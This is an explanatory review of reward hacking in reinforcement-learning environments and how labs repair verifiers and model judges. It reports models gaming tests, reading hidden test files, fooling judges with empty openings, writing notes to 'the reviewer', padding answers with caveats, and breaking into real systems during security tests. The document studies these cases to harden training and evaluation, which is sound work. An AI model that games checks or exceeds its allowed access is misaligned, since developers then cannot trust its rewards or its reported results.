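Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, then ran each test on the project's official fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 61.9% failed on that fix. Some imported code from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of the documented behavior.

In the run without a check against the official fix, another model judged the tests and reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were repaired. Rajan ran the tests and found that only one was. A later version of the pipeline required every test to pass on the official solution and fail on the exploit, and it produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set. Automated repair can therefore work, but only if the new tests are run on real code.

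The repair pipeline can fail silently. In some of Rajan's runs, another job had overwritten the file of exploits, so the model wrote tests against 20 exploits, 19 of which differed from the confirmed ones, and nothing raised an error.

Passing on the official solution is also weak evidence that the hidden tests are fair, because other correct solutions may look quite different. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer solve each task from its revised instructions without having seen the original task or the official solution. They kept the revision only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. In one task, the instructions led agents to report a name as "Sample.app" while the hidden test required "Sample", so the engineers added the missing rule to the instructions.

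Their rules did not allow engineers to rewrite a hidden test to match the instructions. When the tests were at fault, they usually discarded the task. Of 200 tasks that automated audits flagged, 68 were edited, 43 were left unchanged and 89 were dropped. Discarding tasks is quick and safe, but it can remove training material that is hard to replace.

Even this careful repair left some tasks exploitable. Rajan later used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the 642 remaining tasks and found exploits in 23, including a program that was just a lookup table for the 16 queries in the tests. The attacker could read the hidden tests in one of its two attempts at each task, whereas a policy in training normally could not read them.

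A repair that makes a task impossible may do more harm than the original exploit. Anthropic reports that environments a model cannot solve without cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a related finding from a security evaluation in which agents broke into outside systems. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

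### The Gaia2 verifier

Some verifiers use a language model for part of their scoring, and a policy can exploit that part. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) simulates a phone with email, messaging and calendar apps, where an agent carries out a user's requests. The verifier compares the agent's actions with a list written by a human annotator. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent answered, but uses a language model to judge whether free text in the agent's message is equivalent to the annotator's.

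When the researchers used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy learned to exploit it on search tasks, where the final message is the only action that counts, by filling that message with increasingly complex code. In one case, the task was to name the contact who shared the most calendar events with the user. The judge accepted a long, convoluted set of nested conditions that didn't name anyone.

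The researchers added a single check on the message's style and applied it to every task. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. They therefore did not have to repair the search tasks one by one, which would have been laborious.

A style check could also reject unusual honest messages, so it matters whether the verifier accepts correct work. Froger and colleagues altered correct action lists in ways that should or should not change the verdict, and checked that the verifier responded correctly. They also compared its verdicts with human labels on 450 agent runs. Of the runs it accepted, 99% had succeeded, and it accepted 95% of the successful runs. The other 5% would have received no reward in training. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, that share was 11%. The runs came from agents attempting the benchmark, so the comparison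 is better evidence of how the verifier treats honest work than of how well it resists a policy trained to fool it.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic's post of 31 August 2026 describes environment repair across a large lab. In February, while the company was training Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model had started writing these notes on tasks that didn't mention one. It also kept adding excessive disclaimers and caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty.

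Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, which meant discarding three days of training. It also changed the environments to prevent the model from learning them again. Hidden tests would have helped little, since neither habit depended on special-casing a test.

The company did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency toward reward hacking until late in training, and had been expanding its monitoring since then. It began with a few classifiers and eventually had an automated system that checked every environment before and during each run. By spring 2026, however, the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and staff began to fall behind in filtering or fixing exploits and misconfigurations.

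Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. The company avoids this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Staff traced the accident to misconfigurations in the environment code and found other problems that had built up there.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the shared code and the review process, and rewards and environments now had to follow an agreed specification. Each environment's owners tested and fixed it during the freeze. Every repaired environment needed a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

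During the freeze, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repair. This figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations, so the share with exploits may be much smaller. It leaves out any flawed environments the checks missed.

Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer. False alarms make this mistake more likely. Suppose 50 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and a monitor flags 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 45 flawed environments and 95 sound ones, so a reviewer would be right to dismiss about two in three flags and might get used to dismissing them. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the monitors more precise.

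Anthropic again paused higher-risk environments for several weeks after disclosing in July that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. It told Axios that the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending manual review or an improved classifier.

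Anthropic observed the defects and the dismissed flags directly, but it only suspects that the remaining defects contributed to the July incidents and that its quality control may have prevented worse ones. Its main evidence is the experiment in which it deliberately trained a model on hackable environments. That experiment is a reason to worry about late repairs, but it does not show that the much lighter exposure in ordinary training caused the incidents.

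In September, Anthropic published a follow-up that weakens part of the hypothesis. One problem in the incidents was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that it was on the real internet. Researchers found examples of this reasoning in reinforcement learning transcripts, but it did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments did not directly reward it. The researchers found no single root cause, and because their search of the training data focused on biased reasoning, it does not show how the models became willing to take reckless actions to complete a task.

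### Rolling back or training on

After repairing an environment, the team has to decide whether to keep a policy that has already learned the exploit. The growth model roughly estimates how long it takes to train the exploit out. Suppose honest attempts succeed with probability $q$. Before the repair, an exploit that always passes gains $\eta(1-q)$ in log-odds per step. After the repair, it earns no reward, so its log-odds fall by $\eta q$ per step.

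On a task that the policy solves honestly 10% of the time, the exploit therefore disappears nine times more slowly than it spread. With $\eta = 0.1$, its share of outputs takes about 460 steps to fall from half to 1%, or about 92 steps if honest attempts succeed half the time. The difference was smaller in the coding experiment by Beigi, Jin and Huang, where the exploit's log-odds fell by about 0.04 per step under complete tests and rose by about 0.11 per step once the faulty tests returned.

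At ten minutes per step, a three-day rollback discards about 430 steps, so on hard tasks rolling back can take about as long as continuing to train in the repaired environment. Continuing also lets the policy keep improving at other things. But a repaired environment corrects only the behaviour that appears in it, and a habit may have spread elsewhere, as the notes to "the reviewer" did.

Other habits appear mainly in the setting where the model learned them. *Countdown-Code* trained two small models with a prompt that described a loophole, and the models exploited it almost every time. Removing that description from the prompt almost eliminated the hacking. A team that finds the same pattern with its own exploit has less reason to roll back, though it should check on a range of tasks.

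*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two exploits that Cursor, a maker of coding tools, handled by changing the reward. Cursor trains its Composer model on interactions with real users. It used to discard examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor began to count those calls as failures. Later, the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Monitoring showed that the rate of edits was falling, and Cursor stabilised it by changing the reward. The paper mentions no rollback in either case. The model still made plenty of valid calls and edits, so the new reward had good behaviour to reinforce.

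After seeing hacks in early experiments, Xiaomi wrote training examples in which the model recognises its faulty reasoning and returns to the task as specified. It added them to a training stage before reinforcement learning and reports that they improved the model's alignment.

A rollback is harder when a behavior has developed over a long stretch of training, since the last clean checkpoint may be much earlier. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind its July 2026 incident and found that searches for hidden files and evaluation code had become more common and that training had reinforced them. OpenAI quarantined that model's weights.

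A rollback makes most sense when the exploit has spread to unrelated tasks or honest solutions have become rare, provided a recent clean checkpoint exists. If the exploit is confined to tasks the policy can often solve honestly, continuing to train the current model usually loses less progress.

### Environments from outside suppliers

Labs get some of their environments from outside sources. Xiaomi, for example, used some coding tasks from public collections and licensed data vendors. Public evidence about the quality of such tasks is mostly indirect, but it suggests that buyers should expect to repair them.

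SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Its tasks have the same format as many training environments. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. An earlier OpenAI audit had estimated that about 30% were broken. The 66% includes tasks with small changes to their grading files, so it does not mean that two-thirds of the tasks were useless.

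A task can also need more attention as models improve. OpenAI reports that the best score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Once a model can solve most of the sound tasks, faulty tasks account for a growing share of its failures.

Rajan's audits of public training data used a narrower measure and found fewer problems. Among the examples checked, models classified 6.9% of rewarded programs in one set as wrong, 5.4% in another and 2.3% in a third. Nobody labelled these cases by hand. Environments that labs buy privately may be better or worse.

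Outside suppliers can also make mistakes with permissions. All four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment happened in security evaluations built by one partner. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic now asks partners to check the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each challenge has a solution. These rules cover evaluations, but both checks would be just as useful for purchased training environments.

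### Turnaround

Exploits can take minutes or months to detect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. The system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors and focuses on dangers such as unauthorised access. Subtler exploits can take much longer to find. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. The company found this exploit only by using AI monitoring agents.

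Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent a total of 404 hours repairing and validating 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. If each training step takes ten minutes, a repair takes 12 steps, provided an engineer starts at once. In the earlier growth example, an exploit caught at 1% of outputs reached half of them 46 steps later, so a team could repair one environment in time but not a long queue. If 1,000 environments each needed the same amount of work, 23 engineers would take just over two weeks.

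A single environment can return to training quickly, because the edited version can go into the next batch. Cursor can produce, test and release a new Composer checkpoint in about five hours. Recovering from a wider fault takes longer. OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release lasted two weeks, and Anthropic's freeze lasted about a month. A rollback adds the time needed to repeat the discarded training.

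## Searching for exploits before training

Developers who repair an exploit during training usually do so after the policy has been earning reward from it for some time. They can also search for exploits before training. They ask a model to cheat in each environment, repair the exploits it finds, and repeat until the attacks fail or the budget runs out. Models can now do nearly all of this work for a few dollars per environment. The repairs stop many attacks, but a strong attacker that can read the repaired verifier still succeeds more than half the time.

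### How many environments are exploitable

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (*Terminal Wrench*, 2026) audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks in which an agent uses a command line. They told three frontier models, which were not shown the verifier's code, to pass each task's checks without doing the intended work. More than 40,000 attempts turned up 395 tasks that looked exploitable, and a second, more persistent round of attacks confirmed 331 of them. In the most common kind of exploit, the submission passed every test but contained no real logic.

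Two later papers by overlapping teams report the same number of successful exploits, 3,632, but different numbers of exploitable tasks. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists 323, while *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues) lists 409.

| Audit | Tasks attacked | Exploitable | Of these, in SETA | Exploitable in Terminal Bench 2.0 |
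|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | 1,860 | 331 (18%) | 241 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 238 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 238 | 47 of 89 |

The total of 1,968 counts 108 tasks twice because some of the benchmarks overlap. The three counts nearly agree on SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, so almost all of the difference is in the Terminal Bench tasks. Since the number of successful exploits is the same, the gap probably comes from how each team confirmed and counted tasks. On Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the gap is 15% versus 53%.

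These audits also relied on a language model to tell exploits from honest solutions, although people checked the first 49 flagged environments and found no false positives. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) avoided using a judge by planting the exploit themselves. They put the reference solution and the tests in a folder that agents were not supposed to explore, and logged every access. Even with a general warning against unintended solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files on 16% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60%. The log is reliable, but it records only the planted exploit, so these rates are lower bounds on cheating.

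Tasks built for training have similar flaws. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,861 coding tasks from three public training collections. All had passed the usual validation, which requires the tests to fail on the original code and pass on the official fix. An agent wrote plausible wrong fixes and ran them through the scorer used in training. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong fix earned full reward. One task was to repair a function that inverts images, but its only relevant test called the function without checking the result. On another 3,143 tasks, the tests were too strict and could reject correct fixes.

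A fix that passes the tests may be correct even if the attacker was trying to cheat. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for wrong fixes to 49 coding tasks and compared those that passed with the official fix. When the model had not seen the official fix, 28 of its 91 supposed exploits (31%) matched it, apart from formatting. When the model was shown the start of the official fix and told not to use it, only 6 of 141 matched. For a small bug, the shortest program that passes the tests is often the right one. A team that skips this comparison may change a sound verifier so that it rejects the correct answer.

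A fix can also behave differently from the official one without being an exploit. In one training set, Rajan found 169 rewarded fixes that gave a different result from the official fix on a case described in the task. A model reviewed them and classified 91 as harmless, often because they differed only in things like ordering or formatting.

### Separating the verifier from the workspace

Zeng and colleagues begin by moving the verifier out of the agent's reach. Their system runs the reference solution in a disposable copy of the environment, records which files change, and uses this record to list the files a submission needs. After each attempt, it copies only the listed files into a clean container for scoring. The repaired SWE-Bench Pro uses the same defence against tampering.

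The first version of the list usually includes the whole working directory, because leaving out a needed file would make legitimate solutions fail. Later repairs can shorten the list to reduce the risk that a copied file brings an attack into the new container. For example, the verifier might load a helper program that the agent has altered.

Separation alone blocked many attacks. The researchers tested it on 102 Terminal Bench tasks with Claude Opus 5 as the attacker and measured the share of deliberate attempts that earned reward through an exploit. Separation lowered this attack success rate from 69.9% to 30.1% when Opus 5 had no information about the verifier, and from 95.4% to 18.3% when it received descriptions of published exploits, most of which tamper with the verifier's tools. But when Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 96.1%. A test that checks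 too little can still accept a worthless submission in a clean container.

### The hacker-fixer loop

The second stage searches for these weaker checks with the automated hacker-fixer loop introduced earlier. In each round, the hacker model sees the task, the verifier's code and the list of copied files, and has up to three attempts to find an exploit. If a judge confirms an exploit, the fixer model reads the record of the attack and can edit the environment and the file list as well as the verifier.

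The system accepts the edit only if it passes three checks:

1. A reviewer model confirms that the edit does not weaken a real test, hide the tests or change what counts as completing the task.
2. Every saved honest solution still passes.
3. A solver model that has seen neither the verifier nor the reference solution completes the task from the original instructions.

If a check fails, the fixer receives the reasons and tries again. If the edit passes, the hacker attacks the new version in the next round. The loop stops after 15 rounds, or earlier if three attacks in a row fail on a repaired version. This loop resembles the contest between the Hacker and the Auditor in Adversarial Reward Auditing, except that each round produces a code change that an engineer can read.

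On one GPU task, the hacker responded to repairs with new exploits. The verifier checked a submitted routine's output and then timed the routine. After the fixer protected the stored answers, the hacker wrote a routine that gave correct results during the check and skipped the work during timing. The fixer then made the verifier check the timed outputs too, so the hacker's next routine computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer then made the verifier use a new input for every run. Three further attacks failed and the loop stopped, but Opus 5 later found another way to do the work where the timer did not count it.

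Letting the hacker read the verifier's code compensates for using a weaker model. On one GPU task, Zhong and colleagues found an exploit twice with hackers that could read the code, and never in 49 attempts with hackers that could not. Zeng and colleagues also ran their loop with a hacker that could not see the code. When Opus 5 was later able to read the resulting verifiers, it broke them in 91.2% of attempts, compared with 63.1% for verifiers produced by the full method.

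### Results against a stronger attacker

The hacker and fixer in the Terminal Bench experiment were both GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than Opus 5. This imitates the situation before training, when the model available to search for exploits may be weaker than the policy will become. The table shows Opus 5's results by number of repair rounds. Round 0 is the environment after separation but before any repair.

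| State of the environments | Honest solve rate | Attacks without the verifier's code | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Round 0 | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Round 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| Round 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| Round 10 | 91.5% | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| Round 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Success without the code fell by more than four-fifths, and honest performance dropped by about two points. With the code, Opus 5 still succeeded in most attempts, and on 72% of tasks at least one of its three attempts worked. The first two rounds cut this rate by 19 points, and the other thirteen cut it by 14. It was still falling at round 15, so the search had not yet found every exploit.

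The 12.1% success rate for attackers without the verifier's code may understate the risk during training. Those attackers had only three tries per task and no training between them. A policy in training normally cannot read the verifier either, but it receives a reward after each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more common. Over many attempts, it can adapt to what the verifier accepts. The success rate for attackers with the code is closer to a worst case.

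The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which the hacker collects up to 15 successful attacks on the separated environment and the fixer makes one repair that addresses them all. After this repair, the success rate with the code was 83.3% with the three checks in place and 72.5% without them, but the honest solve rate fell to 83.0% without the checks. The full loop beat both versions, though it cost about six times as much per task. Extra spending probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since two rounds of the loop, with at most six attacks per task, brought the success rate down to 76.8%. Attacking the repaired version reveals weaknesses that are hard to see in the original.

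Results varied across other environments. After hardening, Opus 5 never succeeded without the code on 53 GPU tasks from KernelBench, but it still succeeded in 81.1% of attempts with the code. On 155 SETA tasks, its success rate without the code fell from 90.1% to 35.1%, and it still succeeded on half the tasks in at least one of three attempts. SETA's tasks test many different kinds of software, so a repair to one seldom helps with another. All three sets include only tasks that the weaker model could solve, and the Terminal Bench set includes only those it could also exploit, so the success rates before hardening do not represent environments in general.

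Zhong and colleagues had tested an earlier version of the loop, without automatic separation, using Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then served as the attacker. On KernelBench, where it received descriptions of published exploits, its success rate fell from 62% to zero. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, where it received no such descriptions, the rate fell from 39% to 17%. The attacker could not read the verifier in either test, so the zero on KernelBench does not conflict with the 81.1% in the later study.

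KernelBench was easier to harden partly because all its tasks share the same scoring code, so one good repair could protect every task. The researchers let fixers working on different tasks exchange repairs, and the final verifier for one task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

### Keeping honest solutions valid

A verifier that rejects everything cannot be exploited, so attack success alone is a poor measure of a repair. When Zeng and colleagues ran their loop without the three checks, the attack success rate with the code was lower (57.5%), but Opus 5's honest solve rate fell to 71.2%. Most of that drop came in the first two rounds, which brought the rate down to 74.8%.

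Lowering the honest solve rate from 91.2% to 71.2% would help any surviving exploit during training, as the over-strict repair did in the word-count example. In the growth model, the log-odds of an exploit that always passes would then rise more than three times as fast.

The checks partly duplicate one another. Removing the saved solutions lowered the honest solve rate to 87.6%, while removing only the reviewer or only the fresh solver hardly changed it. The fresh solver can still catch errors that saved solutions miss. In one image-classification task, all 11 saved solutions passed after a repair, but the fresh solver wrote a program that depended on a file the verifier no longer received. The fixer added that file to the list of files sent to the verifier and kept its new tests.

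In the KernelBench experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the researchers saved time by checking each repair only against the reference solution, without a fresh solver. The task instructions recommended a standard method for loading custom GPU code, but the reference solution never used it, so the check did not catch the error when the fixers blocked that method along with several exploits. The final verifier stopped every attack in the test set but also rejected every honest submission. One fixer corrected the problem in round 11, but later rounds copied the faulty repair back from other tasks. After the loop, a model relaxed two of the rules, which restored honest pass rates to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7 without letting any of the attacks through.

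A fresh solver can also miss repairs that reject honest solutions. The Terminal Bench version of the same experiment used one, yet honest passes fell from 76% to 65%. For example, a repaired test for a statistics program compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. This blocked submissions that faked success, but also rejected some that used a legitimate variant of the method. One successful solve shows that at least one honest approach still passes, but a policy may use a different one that the test rejects.

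### What a search can miss

The exploits a search finds depend on the model used as the attacker. In Rajan's audit, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), while Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the same prompt, found them in 57.8% on average over three runs. A team that had searched with the older model would have missed more than half of the tasks that the newer one could exploit. Some of those exploits may be valid alternative fixes, since only 21.8% of tasks had one that behaved differently from the official fix on an input described in the task. The newer model also saw part of the official fix, and without it found exploits in only 32.0% of tasks. But the audit still supports the view that a newer model may exploit tasks that an older one could not.

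Repeating a search also finds more exploits. Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28 or 29 tasks in each run, but 35 across all three. If an exploit works in one attempt out of five, three independent attempts will miss it about half the time. An exploit that works once in 1,000 attempts has only a 4% chance of appearing in 45 attempts, the most the loop makes on a task. A policy has many more chances to find it in a training run with 100,000 outputs, particularly when the same flaw affects many tasks.

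Zhong and colleagues argue that a hacker from the same generation as the policy is unlikely to miss exploits the policy would find, because the two learned from similar data. That is plausible at the start of training, but reinforcement learning then changes only the policy. Developers could reduce the resulting gap by using a recent checkpoint of the policy as the hacker and repeating the search during training. Zeng and colleagues suggest continuing the loop as the policy improves, but have not tested this.

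Some weaknesses are easier to find without an attacker. Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them in known ways, such as by adding noise or shuffling rows, and ran them through the real verifiers. Five verifiers accepted outputs they should have rejected. Earlier attacks by a model had failed against all five. The method needs no language model, so its coverage does not depend on an attacker's skill, but it only tests the kinds of corruption someone thought to include.

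Other flaws cannot be fixed by changing the tests. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the developer has to change the environment to make the difference visible or drop the task.

### Effects inside a training run

Attack tests on benchmarks do not measure how much reward hacking a hardened environment would prevent, because the attackers were told to cheat, whereas a policy may find an exploit by chance or never try one. Hardening has to remove an exploit completely to have a lasting effect. In the growth model with $\eta\Delta = 0.1$, making a rare exploit ten times rarer delays its spread by only 23 steps. The number of tasks with no working exploit therefore matters more than the average attack success rate. Across the three benchmarks,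 Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks before hardening without seeing the code. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them (68%).

Two training experiments offer more direct evidence, although neither used the full hacker-fixer loop. Liu and colleagues had a model strengthen the tests for tasks that rewarded wrong fixes. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. On a separate coding benchmark, the model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1% after 200 updates, while the one trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 updates.

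The stronger tests also made training look less successful. By update 250, the model passed all eight attempts on 29% of the tasks under the stronger tests and 41% under the original ones. Some of the successes under the original tests were probably false. But most of the paper's comparisons rest on a single run, and the researchers did not identify which shortcuts the model used. They also checked the repairs mainly by confirming that the official fix passed the new tests and the original code failed them. A later check against specific shortcuts covered only 20 tasks.

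The other experiment found almost no benefit from using more tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python problems. The original tests had about three cases per problem and the replacements about 105, with five training runs for each set. After 400 steps, the model trained on the larger set scored 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems, and the statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. Zhang fixed the plan for this comparison before the data existed, which makes the small difference more credible.

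The original tests overstated the model's success by 8.4 points, and about half of the false passes came from code that was really wrong. But false passes did not become more common during training. The model kept making mistakes it had made before training and never learned to seek out gaps in the tests, so better tests had little exploitation to prevent. Liu and colleagues trained coding agents on much longer tasks with a larger model, which may explain their larger gain. Neither experiment shows how a frontier policy would behave over a long run in hardened environments.

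Zhang's results offer a way to decide where to search. The untrained model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the audit counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count closely tracked where false rewards later occurred during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). A developer with thousands of environments could run a check like this on all of them and reserve the full loop for the worst.

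### Turnaround and cost

The reported costs are small next to those of manual repair, which took engineers 404 hours for SWE-Bench Pro.

| Work | Model cost per task |
|---|---|
| One round of attack proposals, without repair (Rajan) | about $0.03 |
| Up to 15 collected attacks and one repair (Zeng and colleagues) | $0.24 |
| Full loop on Terminal Bench (Zeng and colleagues) | $1.45 |
| Full loop on SETA (Zeng and colleagues) | $1.65 |
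| Full loop on KernelBench (Zeng and colleagues) | $4.42 |

At the SETA price, hardening 10,000 environments would cost about $16,500. The true cost is higher, because the figures for the loop leave out some of the judging and reviewing, as well as the cost of the machines that run the tasks. Dropping the three checks raised the cost on Terminal Bench to $2.08 per task.

The best indication of speed comes from Zhong and colleagues, whose loop took about 24 hours to run 14 rounds on 100 KernelBench tasks, or about 1.7 hours per round of attack, repair and validation. The loop did not test its repairs with a fresh solver, so a safer version would probably take longer.

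If a lab finds exploits, fixes them and validates the fixes before training starts, the policy loses no steps to those exploits and can train in the hardened environment from the first batch. A lab that certifies its environments before each run, as Anthropic now does, could include the search in that process.

Exploits that the search misses still need to be fixed during training. If each training step takes ten minutes, one round at the KernelBench speed takes about 10 steps, and the full 24-hour search takes 144. A single round could finish within the 46 steps available in the earlier growth example, but a full search would require pausing training or temporarily removing the affected environments.

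## Updating model judges: new instructions or new weights

When a policy learns to exploit a model judge, developers can change the judge's instructions or its weights. An edit to the prompt or rubric takes effect at the next batch, but it covers only what someone has written down. Retraining can also correct related errors that nobody listed, but it requires labelled examples and careful validation, and the new judge may score on a different scale.

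### Two repairs for one exploit

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of repair on the same exploit. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each output with a reference answer and replied YES or NO. During training, the policy began to write only an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge kept accepting it. The researchers then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, including a lone colon and a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them.

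| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, standard prompt | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, step-by-step reasoning and a majority of five verdicts | 50.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard prompt | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, step-by-step reasoning and a majority of five verdicts | 40.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained on the same answers plus 20,000 empty openings | 0.1% | 2.9% |

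Asking for reasoning helped the large judge a little and made the small one much worse. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the reference answer, worked far better on mathematics, cutting the large judge's error rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, which a judge often needs to see, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

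To retrain the small judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 existing questions, had another model write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labelled it as incorrect. This required no human labels. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of banned phrases. However, most of the improvement came from the ordinary graded answers, which had already lowered the average from 12.6% to 1.1%.

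The researchers also checked how the retrained judge graded real answers. Its agreement with human graders was almost the same with and without the added examples (0.90 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect). Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.5% on a public benchmark and rose from 82.5% to 84.4% on a harder version. These results are good evidence that the repair did little harm, but weaker evidence that it will last, because the ten responses were fixed in advance and a policy in training could find others.

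### Adding penalties during training

Dynalize, the system that Baldo and colleagues built, automates the first kind of repair. It keeps a reward model as the main source of reward and gives a separate judge a changing list of faults to penalise. Each output's reward is

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,(h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_n)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the number of penalties on the current list, called the buffer. The judge sets $h_j$ to 1 if the output shows fault $j$ and to 0 otherwise. The researchers set the penalty weight, $\lambda$, to 0.5.

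Suppose the reward model gives four replies scores of 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and the first two open with "Okay". Their advantages are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, so training reinforces the opening. A penalty of 0.5 for the opening changes the rewards to 0.7, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and the advantages to 0.05, −0.15, 0.15 and −0.05. Replies that open with "Okay" used to score 0.4 more than the others on average and now score 0.1 less. If the judge caught only half of these openings, the average penalty would be 0.25, and the opening would still become more common, though more slowly.

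A language model called the proposer writes the penalties. Every five steps, it reads 32 outputs, two from each of 16 prompts, along with their scores and the current penalties. Labels mark the outputs with a positive advantage, because training reinforces those. The proposer can add one penalty at a time, and only if it finds the fault in outputs from at least two prompts. A second check discards any new penalty that overlaps with an existing one. The system retires a penalty when no output in a step triggers it.

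The two-prompt rule guards against flukes but delays detection. If a habit appears independently in 10% of outputs and the proposer always recognises it, each check has an 84% chance of finding it under at least two prompts. If it appears in 1% of outputs, the chance is 4%.

Baldo and colleagues trained one model for counselling and another for creative writing, each with and without Dynalize. They graded counselling on MindEval, which rates simulated therapy conversations from 1 to 6, and stories on a benchmark scored out of 100. The late scores average several checkpoints from steps 150 to 200.

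| Benchmark score | Reward model only | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, late in training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Creative writing, late in training | 56.0 | 60.8 |

Dynalize improved the best checkpoint as well as the late ones, so it did more than early stopping could. The counselling score still slipped from 3.92 to 3.80 by the last step, so some overoptimisation remained. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other graders gave it similar or larger leads in counselling (0.46 and 0.64 points, against 0.45 from GLM 5.2). The biggest gain was in natural, unformulaic language, which rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while clinical accuracy rose by only 0.19 points.

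The counselling run accumulated 20 penalties, the first at step 5 and the last at step 187. They covered faults such as asking several questions at once and explaining the science behind an exercise when the patient had not asked. Rare faults disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates. Replies opening with "Okay" spread just as they had without Dynalize until step 47, when the run gained a penalty on conversational filler that gives "Okay, so" as an example.

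An automatically written penalty can also discourage good behaviour. One counselling penalty targeted disclaimers before an observation, such as "tell me if this misses the mark", which a careful counsellor might use. The benchmark's score for ethical and professional conduct was higher with Dynalize, so there is no sign of serious harm overall, but Dynalize does not test each new penalty on replies known to be good.

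The experiments also trained on one task at a time, with similar prompts. A large run mixes many environments, and behavior that is a fault in one may be desirable in another. Because the proposer works from outputs, Dynalize can respond to a habit only after it becomes visible in them.

### Retraining on the exploits Dynalize found

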